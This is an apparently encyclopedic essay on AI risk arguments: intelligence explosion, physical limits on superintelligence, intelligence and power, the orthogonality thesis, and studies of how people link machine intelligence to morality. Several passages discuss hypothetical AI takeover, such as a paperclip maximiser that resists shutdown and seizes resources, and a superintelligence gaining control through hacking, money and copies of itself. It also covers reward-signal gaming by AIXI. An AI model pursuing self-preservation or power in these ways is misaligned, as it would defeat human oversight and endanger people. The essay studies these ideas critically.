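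How long each generation takes matters too. Chalmers quotes a 1996 essay in which Yudkowsky imagined machines that double their own speed after every two years of work, as they experience it. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The second takes one, because the machines now think twice as fast, and the third takes six months. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, they would complete infinitely many doublings within four years. This is physically impossible, but Chalmers thinks such a process might still push speed and intelligence towards their physical limits.

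Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can reach infinity by a definite date only if the time per generation shrinks rapidly towards zero. If every generation takes at least a month to train and test, growth may become extremely fast, but never infinitely fast. Ord expects any period of faster-than-exponential growth to end when developers can no longer shorten the time per generation.

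Economists usually model the feedback with an equation. In a version that Ord explains, and with the amount of computing power held fixed, it is

rate of improvement = k × A^(1 + λ − β)

- A is how efficiently AI uses computing power. Doubling A lets the same computers run twice as many digital researchers.
- k is a constant.
- λ, the Greek letter lambda, measures how much extra researchers help. At 1, doubling their number doubles the rate of progress. At 0.6, it raises progress by only about half, because researchers duplicate one another's work.
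- β, beta, measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

If λ equals β, growth is exponential. If λ is larger, A goes to infinity by a definite date, and if β is larger, growth is slower than exponential. So in this model, the dispute about an intelligence explosion is about whether extra digital researchers speed up progress more than the growing difficulty of research slows it.

Ord thinks "labour explosion" would be a better name for the result, because the equation describes a growing workforce of equally intelligent researchers. He also thinks the equation's form makes infinite growth look too easy. If the rate of improvement is A × log A, for example, growth eventually overtakes every exponential but never reaches infinity.

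### Reasons to expect a slowdown

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) gives five reasons to doubt that artificial intelligence will improve at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. The first is that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. Many things grow explosively for a while and then level off. For example, a well-known model from 1960 predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but it is a little over eight billion.

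Thorstad's second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in computer chips fell by a factor of 18, and chips kept improving only because companies spent far more on research. Thorstad argues that digital researchers would face the same trouble, because the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, whoever works on them.

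Genewein and colleagues agree that research gets harder, but point out that digital researchers are much easier to multiply than human ones. They estimate that better chips, larger budgets and better algorithms together increase the effective supply of computing power about tenfold a year. At that rate, after little more than a year a company could run 18 times as many digital researchers at the same cost, whereas the chip industry needed decades to expand its human research effort that much. This is a good reply for the thinking part of research, but a much weaker one for the experiments.

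Thorstad's third reason concerns bottlenecks such as these. By Amdahl's law, speeding up nine-tenths of a process can make the whole at most ten times as fast. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to investigate whether more thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power to run experiments. If so, a growing number of digital researchers could keep speeding up progress on the same computers. Otherwise, they would have to wait for computing time to run their experiments.

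As computing power became cheaper compared with staff, the companies used more of it per employee. The economists measured the strength of this shift on a scale where anything above 1 means that thinking and computing power can largely replace each other. Their first model gave 2.58. But testing an idea on a large model takes more computing power than testing it on a small one, so their second model counted how many near-full-size experiments each company could run. That gave −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra thinking without extra experiments achieves nothing. The data were thin, with 27 yearly observations and a guess at how much computing power went to research, and are compatible with either result.

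The fourth reason is physical. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, so they can't keep shrinking for long, and packing more of them together makes chips overheat.

Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvement.

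This last objection depends on the scale. Chess ratings did rise by roughly equal steps, but under the standard formula every extra 400 points multiplies a player's ratio of points won to points lost against the same opponent by ten. The same progress is therefore linear when measured by rating and exponential when measured by this ratio. Chalmers similarly concedes that his own argument may succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on another.

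Thorstad is most persuasive when he criticises Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers observes that Turing was not very different from an average person, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. The example also conflates intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still could not have done what he did.

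Ceglowski raised a different doubt in 2016. He said he couldn't make himself a great neurosurgeon by operating on the part of his brain that is good at neurosurgery, because brains are too interconnected, and he suspected that AI systems would be too. Developers avoid this problem by using a finished system to write code and produce training data for the next one, rather than operating on the system itself. By 2025, *AlphaEvolve*, a Google DeepMind system, had found improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1%. This is the kind of feedback Good described, but a few such gains are weak evidence of an intelligence explosion. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) points out that a large gain in one generation doesn't necessarily make the next one come sooner.

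Even if Thorstad is right about all of this, he has not shown that there is a ceiling near the human level. He notes that intelligence doubling every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. That is too slow for the explosion he has in mind, but it would still leave people far behind. Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is a decision not to go further. Governments might forbid the work, or an AI+ might decide that creating a more powerful successor was against its own interests.

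### Limits on any mind

However a superintelligence came about, it would have to obey the laws of physics. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about six centimetres in one clock cycle of a five-gigahertz chip. A mind spread across a planet could be enormous, but its distant parts could not exchange signals as fast as each one thinks. A signal to Mars takes between 3 and 22 minutes, so no mind on Earth could react in time to steady a Martian rover as it began to slip.

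Computing also takes energy. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A one-gigawatt power station could therefore power at most about 3.5 × 10²⁹ erasures a second. This limit is far above the brain's estimated rate. If Bostrom's rough figure of 10¹⁷ operations a second for the brain is right, and each operation erases one bit, the brain uses about 70,000 times the minimum energy.

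Some knowledge takes time to gather because the processes being studied are slow. To find out whether a treatment given at 50 prevents dementia at 75, researchers may have to wait 25 years. A good enough simulation would be faster, but they would need to know a great deal about the ageing brain to build one, and some of that knowledge might also have to come from slow experiments.

Other information is missing. If two people had a conversation in 1400 and it left no trace, no mind could recover what they said, however intelligent it was. Laplace's demon could work out the past and the future only because Laplace imagined it knowing the exact position of everything, which no real mind could measure.

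Small errors in measurement matter most in chaotic systems such as the weather, where they grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. Measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more accurately would extend useful forecasts by only about 20 days, and a million times more accurately by about 40. In the real atmosphere the gain would be even smaller, because very small disturbances grow faster than large ones.

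Some problems are well defined and come with all the necessary information, but would take far too much computation to solve. If each extra item in a problem doubles the work, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more items in the same time. Chess has about 10⁴⁴ legal positions. A machine that examined a billion billion of them every second would need about a billion times the age of the universe to finish. Mathematicians have proved that when chess is extended to larger boards, any program that can work out the winner from every position needs time that grows exponentially with the size of the board.

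Many other limits of this kind are only conjectures. One, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, concerns how slow every method must be on a certain family of logic puzzles. Genewein and colleagues list candidate refutations of it among recent AI results.

There are also questions that no general method can answer, even with unlimited time. The best-known example is Turing's 1936 result about programs that never stop. Suppose a perfect checker could report whether any given program would ever stop. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker reports. If the checker reports "stops", the program runs forever, and if it reports "runs forever", the program stops. The checker is wrong either way, so no perfect checker exists. The same limit applies to any mind whose thinking a computer could carry out, however intelligent.

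### What the limits leave open

Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that, for several reasons, limits like these rarely settle whether a superintelligence could do a particular thing, such as stop people from ageing or return the climate to its pre-industrial state.

Many of the limits concern perfect answers or the hardest cases. Nobody can build a checker that works out, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, but anyone can see that a program which just counts upwards never will. Examining every chess position is also impossible, but the chess program Stockfish plays far better than any person without doing so. Delivery companies find good routes through thousands of stops, although finding the very best route may be infeasible.

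The physical limits are also too general to help answer most questions about what is possible. For example, the minimum energy for erasing a bit has no obvious bearing on whether a drug could repair old cells. No known law of physics forbids such a drug, but that doesn't show it is possible or that anyone could develop it within a lifetime. The answer depends on details of biology that nobody knows yet.

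A mind that can't do one thing may be able to do another that serves the same purpose. A superintelligence couldn't predict which day next year a storm will flood a town, but it might design a cheap sea wall. It could also estimate how often such storms will come, since long-run averages are much easier to predict than the weather on a single day.

A feat is clearly out of reach only when it conflicts directly with one of the limits, as a one-minute message to Mars or a perfect program checker would. For nearly everything else, people have to study the particular problem to learn whether it can be solved.

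### Intelligence and power

Power is the ability to bring about what one wants. Intelligence helps, but so do money, equipment, legal rights and the cooperation of others. Ceglowski made this point in 2016 with examples about animals. He said Stephen Hawking could have spent his whole career studying cat psychology and still not have talked his own cat into a carrier. He also described how Australia sent soldiers with machine guns in the 1930s against emus that were damaging farms, but the emus scattered and the soldiers gave up.

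The emus' victory didn't last. The government later paid a bounty for each dead bird, and hunters claimed more than 57,000 bounties in six months of 1934. Intelligence helped people replace a failed plan with one that worked, but the new plan also needed public money to pay the hunters.

Ceglowski's assumption that an early AI would sit on a server and have to get everything it wanted by talking is out of date, because AI systems now work as agents that write and run code. Genewein and colleagues cite an OpenAI system that found nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, the operating system that most servers use. Each flaw could let someone with limited access to a machine take over more of it. The system also drafted repairs, but a mind that wanted control of other people's computers could use the same skill.

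His best objection has held up better. He said that if Intel's greatest chip designers were stranded on a desert island, they would need centuries to make a microchip. Their ability depends on mines, factories and millions of other people. A superintelligence would depend on these too, at least at first.

The researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a more recent case in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and regard it as transformative, but argue that the speed of its effects will depend mainly on how quickly people and organisations change. The history of electricity supports them. Power stations opened in the 1880s, but American factories saw the largest gains only in the 1920s, after their owners had rebuilt them around electric motors. Similarly, an AI system might design a drug in an afternoon,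 but doctors could not prescribe it until after trials, approval and manufacture.

On the opposing view, a superintelligence could obtain whatever it lacked. Chalmers expects AI+ systems to find new ways of exploiting energy, and thinks something similar applies to money and social resources. A system could sell its work, rent more computers with the proceeds and run more copies of itself, which would earn more. It could hire people to do what it couldn't do itself. Slow organisations might also lose business to ones that let machines decide.

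Both sides are partly right about electricity. Some of the delay came from working out how to arrange a factory around the new motors, which a superintelligence could do very quickly. The rest came from putting up buildings and replacing machinery that still worked. Gaining trust and legal permission would also take time, unless the system could do without them.

How much power a superintelligence could gain depends partly on how suddenly it appears. In his 2014 book, as Thorstad explains, Bostrom argues that a machine that became superintelligent within days or months could dominate the world before any rival caught up. If progress is slower, other groups have time to build their own systems and governments have time to react. Anyone who drops the idea of a sudden explosion in intelligence but still expects a machine to take over must therefore explain how it could use hacking, money and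 influence to gain control over everyone. Thorstad thinks nobody has yet done this in enough detail.

A mind would also have to want power, or something that power would help it get. Ceglowski says the smartest person he ever met was a former roommate who spent his time lying around and playing *World of Warcraft*.

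## Can intelligence be separated from values?

A very intelligent mind could probably have almost any final goal, including a pointless or terrible one. Bostrom calls this claim the *orthogonality thesis*. The arguments for it make a good case that such minds are possible. They show much less about how hard each kind would be to build, and almost nothing about which kinds people will build. Some critics object that the thesis is true only of a narrow sort of intelligence, and others argue that intelligent agents don't have fixed final goals.

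### The thesis and the paperclip example

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He means that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal", just as a point on a graph can be far along one axis and anywhere on the other.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to whatever goals an agent has, and leaves out rationality in any richer sense. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be superb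 at planning how to satisfy it.

The usual illustration of the thesis is an AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, an example that *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) credits to a 2003 paper by Bostrom. Such a machine might begin by running a factory well. As it became more capable, it would look for more metal and energy. It would also try to stop anyone from switching it off, because it could not make paperclips while off. Eventually it would turn all the matter it could reach, including human bodies, into paperclips.

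The machine in this story could predict people's horror better than any psychologist. It doesn't hate anyone, but their horror would matter to it only if it slowed production. Survival and resources are instrumental goals for the machine, and Bostrom argues that they would be useful to agents with almost any final goal. He gives other examples of odd final goals, such as counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. These examples illustrate what might be possible and aren't forecasts. Hardly anyone thinks such goals are worth pursuing for their own sake, so if a superintelligence could have one of them, it could presumably have nearly any goal.

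### Hume's theory, and what is left without it

Bostrom first argues against the intuition that a clever mind must resemble a clever person. Like Yudkowsky, who compares the village idiot with Einstein, he points out that people differ very little from one another compared with the full range of possible minds. Human motives come from a particular evolutionary history, which a machine need not share. This removes one reason to expect human-like goals in machines, but it doesn't show that every other goal is possible.

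David Hume's account of motivation gives stronger support to the view that intelligence can be separated from values. According to the Humean theory, beliefs alone never move anyone to act, because acting also takes a desire. Someone who believes it is raining picks up an umbrella only if she wants to stay dry. Similarly, someone who believes that giving to charity is right will give only if he wants to do what is right, or wants something else that giving would bring. If Hume was right, a mind could learn everything there is to know without gaining a new final goal, since learning only adds beliefs.

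Many philosophers reject Hume's theory, so Bostrom describes three ways in which the thesis could be true without it:

- Some beliefs might motivate by themselves, but a strong enough desire could outweigh them. A paperclip maximiser might feel a slight pull towards kindness and always feel a stronger one towards paperclips.
- A mind might become extremely intelligent without ever forming the beliefs that motivate.
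- A mind might be so alien that it has nothing like human beliefs or desires, and still steer the world towards some outcome.

The first is the most convincing, because people often act against their moral beliefs when they want something badly enough. The second fits poorly with the definition of superintelligence, since a mind that excels in virtually all fields should excel at ethics too. Bostrom suggests that an agent could plan perfectly while lacking a faculty it needs to grasp moral facts fully. That is conceivable, but the definition allows only a few such gaps. The third is hard to judge, because nobody knows what such a mind would be like.

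### Goals that don't fit

Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends Bostrom's orthogonality thesis but concedes that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". Some exceptions involve size. A very simple mind cannot hold a very complicated goal, and even a powerful mind could not function if its goal took five planets' worth of material to write down, or if it needed twenty years to check what the goal was.

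Other exceptions are goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. A mind that can alter itself would not stay intelligent for long if it urgently wanted to be stupid, or if it wanted to impress people who wanted it to be stupid. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky adds goals that dictate how an agent must think, such as making paperclips for some ultimate reason other than valuing paperclips.

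The orthogonality thesis includes impossible goals, because it concerns what an intelligent agent can aim at, whether or not it can succeed. A mind could spend its life trying to make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, though it would never succeed. Armstrong gives the example of an agent that wants to disprove a basic rule of logic. It would soon realise that it had to prove logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally attempted.

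Armstrong therefore defends a restricted version of the orthogonality thesis, in which highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal isn't unworkably complex and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. These conditions exclude very few of the goals people worry about. For example, a highly intelligent agent could still have the final goal of making paperclips.

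### Possible, easy or likely?

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for at least three claims. The weakest is that highly intelligent minds with almost any goal are possible. Yudkowsky's "strong form" is that such a mind need not be more complicated or less efficient than its goal requires. The boldest claim is that intelligence and goals will be unrelated in practice, so knowing how intelligent an AI is would not help people predict its goals.

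The first claim does not imply the last, because two things can be separable and still tend to occur together. A powerful engine will fit in a car of any colour, but many Ferraris are red, so learning that a car has a Ferrari engine makes it more likely that the car is red.

Most of the arguments support only the possibility of separating intelligence from values. Yudkowsky points out that there are 2^1,000,000 possible descriptions of minds that are a million bits long, so the claim that at least one of these minds wants paperclips has that many chances to be true. He admits that the same argument works for any property a mind might have. But it fails if the property is impossible, just as no collection of triangles, however large, includes one with four sides.

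Armstrong appeals to AIXI, the ideal agent with the highest Legg–Hutter score. AIXI pursues reward, and a designer can attach that reward to any measurable goal. It plans the same way whether the reward comes from curing diseases or making paperclips. Strictly speaking, though, AIXI's goal is the reward signal itself, so a false report of paperclips would serve that goal as well as a true one.

The preprint *Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis* raises a different objection to this use of AIXI. Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI's performance depends on its reference machine, and the preprint concludes from this that intelligence is tied to embodiment. But the dependence shows only that AIXI's success depends on how well its initial assumptions suit its surroundings. A bad reference machine would hamper an AIXI built to cure diseases as much as one built to make paperclips.

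To extend the argument from AIXI to a machine that could exist, Armstrong imagines asking an agent with AIXI's impossible resources to design a real machine with some goal G. Anyone who thinks that no intelligent machine could have goal G must believe that this agent would fail, that a human society would fail even with a million years and vast resources, and that no course of evolution could produce such a machine. Armstrong finds all this incredible. He acknowledges, though, that every item follows from the claim that no such machine can exist, so the length of the list adds no independent evidence. The list is useful for getting doubters to say what the obstacle would be.

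His arguments about machines that people could build are more practical. Human goals range from a saint's to a serial killer's, and a machine modelled on people could presumably have any of them. Engineers could go further by building a machine in two parts. One part would check progress towards a chosen goal and punish failure. The other would do the thinking and aim only to avoid punishment, much as a person with a gun to his head will work hard at almost anything.

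Armstrong's best argument about superintelligence involves an "oracle", a system that answers questions about the world far better than any human can. Suppose someone connects an oracle to an ordinary human-level AI with goal G. Before every decision, the AI asks the oracle which option would best achieve G, then takes that option. Together they act as a superintelligence with goal G, and nobody had to give the oracle any particular goal. The argument assumes that the oracle would answer anyone truthfully, but an oracle that cared about people might refuse to help with some goals, or lie.

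Armstrong argues mainly against *convergence*, the idea that every superintelligence people could build would end up with one of a small set of goals. He admits that his arguments are weaker against what he calls *incompleteness*, the idea that no superintelligence could have certain large categories of goals. Incompleteness alone would make the orthogonality thesis false.

### Would a strange goal be a handicap?

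Yudkowsky supports the strong form with a thought experiment in which aliens credibly promise people a million dollars of new wealth for every paperclip they make. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. They would remember to eat and do any research that helped. A machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same questions, with the same answers. It could see as well as anyone that physics is useful for making things, so it would have reason to study electromagnetism even if it were not curious by nature.

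Yudkowsky accepts that the strong form would be false if valuing paperclips required a mental blind spot, but he sees no reason to expect one. A paperclip maximiser with such a blind spot would keep its goal only because it failed to notice how pointless paperclips are, and this failure would impair the rest of its thinking.

The alien example is persuasive about the thinking a goal requires, but it doesn't show how easily a mind could acquire that goal. Bostrom notes that a combination of intelligence and goal can be possible without being easy to produce. He thinks it would be easier to give a machine a simple goal, such as counting sand, than a human-like set of values. According to Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considers it a significant possibility, though not the most likely one, that only some goals can stay stable in powerful real systems, and that human-friendly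 goals are not among them. In that case the thesis would be false, and people would be worse off than if it were true.

*Orthogonality is expensive*, a forum post, argues that completely separating goals from intelligence is possible but very inefficient. A system that must be ready to serve any goal can't take many shortcuts, while one built for particular goals can reuse what it has learned about recurring patterns. Real designs will therefore compromise. This is a good reason to doubt that engineers will build one general-purpose mind and give it whatever goal they like. It is a weaker objection to the paperclip maximiser, which has only one goal and could take every shortcut that helps with it.

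### Will intelligence and goals go together in practice?

Armstrong begins his paper by noting that scientists' politics and morals have varied widely. Darwin was humane, Newton was vindictive, and Shirō Ishii, a microbiologist, ran Japan's wartime programme of lethal experiments on prisoners. Aaronson, on the other hand, has observed that very few of the twentieth century's great scientists supported the Nazis, and Dung quotes him with some sympathy in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* Neither observation rests on a representative sample, and even a representative one would cover only people, who all have similar brains and mostly grow up among others who teach them right from wrong.

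There are reasons to expect intelligence and values to be connected in machines as well. Most developers want to build AI that helps people, and they train it largely on human writing. Predicting how people will behave may also be hard without something like their social feelings. Dung describes the philosopher Peter Railton's view that learning to notice what matters morally and learning to notice what matters in other ways may depend on each other. If so, a machine that learned one well would by default learn the other. Dung replies that such a machine would be good at moral reasoning but would not necessarily care about the result. He argues that to undermine the thesis, someone would have to show that a mind needs particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities.

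The claim that strange minds could exist is compatible with all of these possibilities and doesn't make any of them less likely. Armstrong draws the modest conclusion that AI designers can't count on intelligence alone to produce good goals, so they have to work on the goals directly. This follows from even the weakest version of the thesis, and it is enough to answer anyone who thinks a superintelligence would be safe simply because it was so clever.

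### Müller and Cannon's objection

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis on one reading but think it can't do the job for which people most often use it. That job is to support an argument about human extinction:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people could not control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
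3. So superintelligent AI might wipe out humanity.

They believe both premises are true only if the word "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. A simpler argument with the same fault is that feathers are light and nothing light is dark, so no feathers are dark.

People reading the first premise imagine something like a human mind, only much better. Human minds have reflective general intelligence, which includes the ability to examine and revise one's own goals. In the second premise, "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to achieve a given goal. Getting better at this does not change the goal. The obvious fix is to use one meaning in both premises, and Müller and Cannon try this with each meaning.

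If both premises are about reflective general intelligence, the second looks doubtful. A person brought up to care only about counting sand could think about that goal, find it silly and give it up. People sometimes revise their goals for moral reasons, and a mind far better than ours at everything should be able to do the same. Defenders of the thesis would have to explain why it couldn't or wouldn't.

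If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the first looks doubtful. AlphaGo plays Go far better than any person, but it threatens no one because it considers only the board. To become dangerous, it would have to consider facts outside the game, such as that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep deciding what the problem is and may choose to lose a battle to win the war. An AI that escaped human control would need to think like the general. They ask why an AI that could do that wouldn't also question its own goal.

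Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary "AlphaGo+++". In the usual stories, it can think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, and it can work out that killing everyone would improve its chances of winning. Yet it apparently can't think that good play is a more honourable way to win than bribery, or that some things matter more than Go. To them, this limit on what it can think seems arbitrary.

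They consider two ways to rescue the argument. The first is that no goal is better than any other, so reflection could not reveal a better one. The second is that a machine might see that its goal is wrong but have no motivation to change it. Either might work, but both are controversial philosophical claims that need their own defence, and they complain that people who warn of extinction seldom provide one. They still think a purely instrumental AI could do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

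### Häggström's reply

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) answers that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, since otherwise it would lack an ability that people have. He expects that it would sometimes do so, but doubts that it would change the goal as a result.

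Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers whether to protect ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and because it hasn't changed its goal yet, that standard is the number of paperclips. It will nearly always keep its current goal, because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

There are exceptions, in which an agent's existing goal gives it a reason to adopt a new one. Häggström imagines a stronger AI that captures the paperclip maximiser and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless its captive adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems. If the captive agrees, its captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. The captive calculates that agreeing will lead to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal. Bostrom describes a gentler case, in which an agent makes keeping its promises a final goal so that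 others will trust it.

In the case of AlphaGo+++, Häggström distinguishes considering a thought from concluding that it is true. The machine can consider whether killing everyone would be bad, just as people can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the machine will rightly conclude that killing everyone would not be bad. If "bad" means something else, such as breaking the Ten Commandments, the machine can agree that killing everyone would be bad and still not care.

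When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why the machine couldn't rise above its narrow outlook and choose a worthier goal, Häggström answered that a machine which did so would never really have had paperclips as its final goal. He admits to "a bit of circularity" here, because his answer assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable goal of that kind, which is part of what he is trying to prove. His reasoning would fail if there were moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover and then have to obey, though he doubts that there are.

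Häggström has the stronger argument about AlphaGo+++. "Stepping back" can mean taking more facts into account, or it can mean asking whether the goal is worth having. A burglar who considers the alarm, the neighbours and the resale price of silver is doing the first, but he hasn't asked whether he should be a burglar. Most of the thoughts the machine is supposed to have are like the burglar's, because they are relevant to winning, while most of the thoughts it is supposed to lack are not, so the line between them isn't arbitrary. A machine could therefore be dangerous without asking whether its goal is worth having. Dung also points out that it might not even need to be a superintelligence, if it were better than people in enough strategically important fields.

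So Müller and Cannon are wrong to call the argument invalid. Both premises can be about the same reflective mind, as long as reflection need not lead it to goals that are safe for people. But they raise a fair doubt about whether the second premise is true of such a mind, and the paperclip story doesn't remove that doubt. Häggström's machine always judges its goal by that same goal because he imagined it with no other. People have many concerns and can use one to criticise another. An ambitious lawyer who notices that she never sees her children may cut back her hours.

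Dung replies that a machine's final goal might be more like the human need for food or air, which people don't give up after reflection. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because hunger strikers refuse food for a cause. He also suggests that the thesis might be true of machines but false of people, which is possible, since the two acquire their goals in very different ways.

If a superintelligence revised its goals, the new ones might not be better. People who rethink their lives sometimes become kinder and sometimes join violent movements. At Armstrong's suggestion, Häggström pictures a mind's changing goals as a path through a space of possible goals, and asks where such paths can end. If the orthogonality thesis is right, they can end almost anywhere. If every sufficiently intelligent mind must discover and obey the true morality, they all end in the same place. There could also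 be a moderate number of endpoints, some good for people and some terrible, and the one a mind reaches would depend on its starting goals. Designers would then have less freedom than the thesis suggests, but would still have to choose those starting goals carefully.

### Do intelligent agents have final goals at all?

The systems theorist Francis Heylighen thinks that the paperclip maximiser is a poor model of any real intelligence. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) argues that evolution built many separate values into living things, such as a dislike of bitter tastes that makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry. These values often conflict, which is useful because each one keeps the others from going to extremes. They also direct attention to what is relevant. A machine that judged everything by its effect on paperclips would have more to consider than any computer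 could get through, including every possible threat to its factory, from rust to nesting birds, every remedy for each threat, and every way the remedies might interfere with one another.

This rules out finding the best possible plan, but a paperclip maximiser could manage with a good one, as Stockfish does in chess. People working for Yudkowsky's aliens would not need a complete list of hazards before they opened a factory. The machine would need a sense of what matters for making paperclips, but Heylighen hasn't shown that this must come with a sense of what matters morally. His argument is stronger as a claim about language models, which he thinks learn human knowledge and human values together because their training texts contain both. That would be a reason to expect intelligence and values to go together in machines trained this way.

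Peli Grietzer's *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, February 2026) goes further and argues that rational people take part in *practices*, such as mathematics, friendship and art, and don't have final goals. The main example is Terence Tao's account of good mathematics, in which the best work fits into a larger story and leads to more good work. Splitting this into a goal and the means to it would be artificial, because a mathematician doesn't do good mathematics today merely to bring about more of it later, but she also wouldn't think it good if it led nowhere.

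Grietzer sums up the pattern as "promote x x-ingly" and applies it to virtues too. Someone who values kindness tries to make the world kinder by being kind. A machine that only maximised the total amount of kindness would commit any cruelty that raised the total.

Grietzer also gives a rough formula. The agent scores each possible action by adding two numbers, one for how kind the action is and one for how much kindness the agent can expect to show in future. Both have an upper limit, and the limit on the second is lower. Suppose the limits are 10 and 3:

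| Action | Kindness now (at most 10) | Future kindness (at most 3) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very kind, with little later effect | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Slightly less kind, with a large later effect | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Cruel, with a large later effect | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The agent chooses the second action, giving up a little kindness now for much more later. It would never choose the cruel one, however much kindness that led to later, because the future can add at most 3 points.

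Grietzer thinks that AI systems of this kind would be safer than maximisers, and also more stable, because doing something well often creates the conditions for doing it well again. But Grietzer acknowledges that an AI devoted to mathematics might count taking over the Earth's resources for computing as part of doing mathematics. An AI marriage counsellor on Mars might also take over those resources to help one couple. To prevent this, Grietzer proposes that the AI treat kindness, honesty and respect as practices that govern everything else it does.

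Grietzer disputes the assumption that any advanced AI would have to be a maximiser. Häggström relies on a similar assumption when he has his machine judge every possible change by a single standard. Grietzer doesn't refute the claim that a paperclip maximiser is possible, and grants that single-minded maximisers may be a natural kind of agent. Grietzer also grants that an agent with practices can still be described as maximising something, although the description would look contrived.

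Replacing goals with practices also doesn't settle whether an intelligent mind's practices would be good. Conquest can be a practice in much the same sense as mathematics. An empire that conquers well gains soldiers, money and experience that help it conquer again, and its generals may admire a brilliant campaign for its own sake. A highly intelligent agent could promote conquest by conquering and still fit Grietzer's formula.

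## Would a superintelligence find out what is right, and would it care?

If there are moral truths, a superintelligence might well be better than people at finding them, though it is unclear how anyone could check its answers. Many people expect a more intelligent machine to be more moral, but philosophers have not found a convincing reason why a machine that knew these truths would have to care about them. Even if it did care, it might do things that people would hate.

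### What people assume

In *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?*, the psychologists Myers and Everett (2026) report nine studies of whether people infer a machine's morality from its intelligence. The studies had 3,895 participants, mostly British. Myers and Everett registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

In one study, participants read about either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom. Some were told that experts rated the agent's intelligence extremely high, and others that experts rated it very low. Participants expected the intelligent agents to be more moral, whether human or machine. In another study, the agent started with very low intelligence, and then a breakthrough in machine learning, or a pill in Tom's case, made it superhumanly intelligent. Participants rated both agents as more moral after the change, and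 the increase was larger for the AI.

A "moral" agent could be one that knows the rules or wants to follow them, so later studies separated the two. *Moral competence* covered understanding moral norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, and explaining why an action was wrong. *Moral motivation* covered wanting to avoid harm, help others and be fair. The psychologists also told participants to think of intelligence only as an agent's ability to achieve its goals, whatever they were.

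In a before-and-after study with 362 people, the breakthrough raised ratings of moral competence by about 2.5 points on a seven-point scale for the AI and 2.4 for Tom. Ratings of moral motivation rose by about 1.75 points for the AI and 0.84 for Tom. Participants also trusted the AI more after the breakthrough, but their trust in Tom hardly changed. In the last study, 365 people said directly how much the breakthrough would change each trait, and again expected both competence and motivation to increase.

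Greater intelligence made the AI seem less dangerous to participants in two studies, more dangerous in several others, and neither in the rest. Myers and Everett suggest that people expect an intelligent AI to be less inclined to do harm but more capable of it.

The finding about motivation has other possible explanations. If participants thought that a very unintelligent program has no motives at all, their higher ratings for more intelligent programs partly reflect a change from no motives to some. Participants may also have assumed that an AI's developers would make it behave well. People don't always link intelligence to morality. Myers and Everett cite an earlier study in which participants judged people with superhuman abilities from brain implants or similar technology to be less moral.

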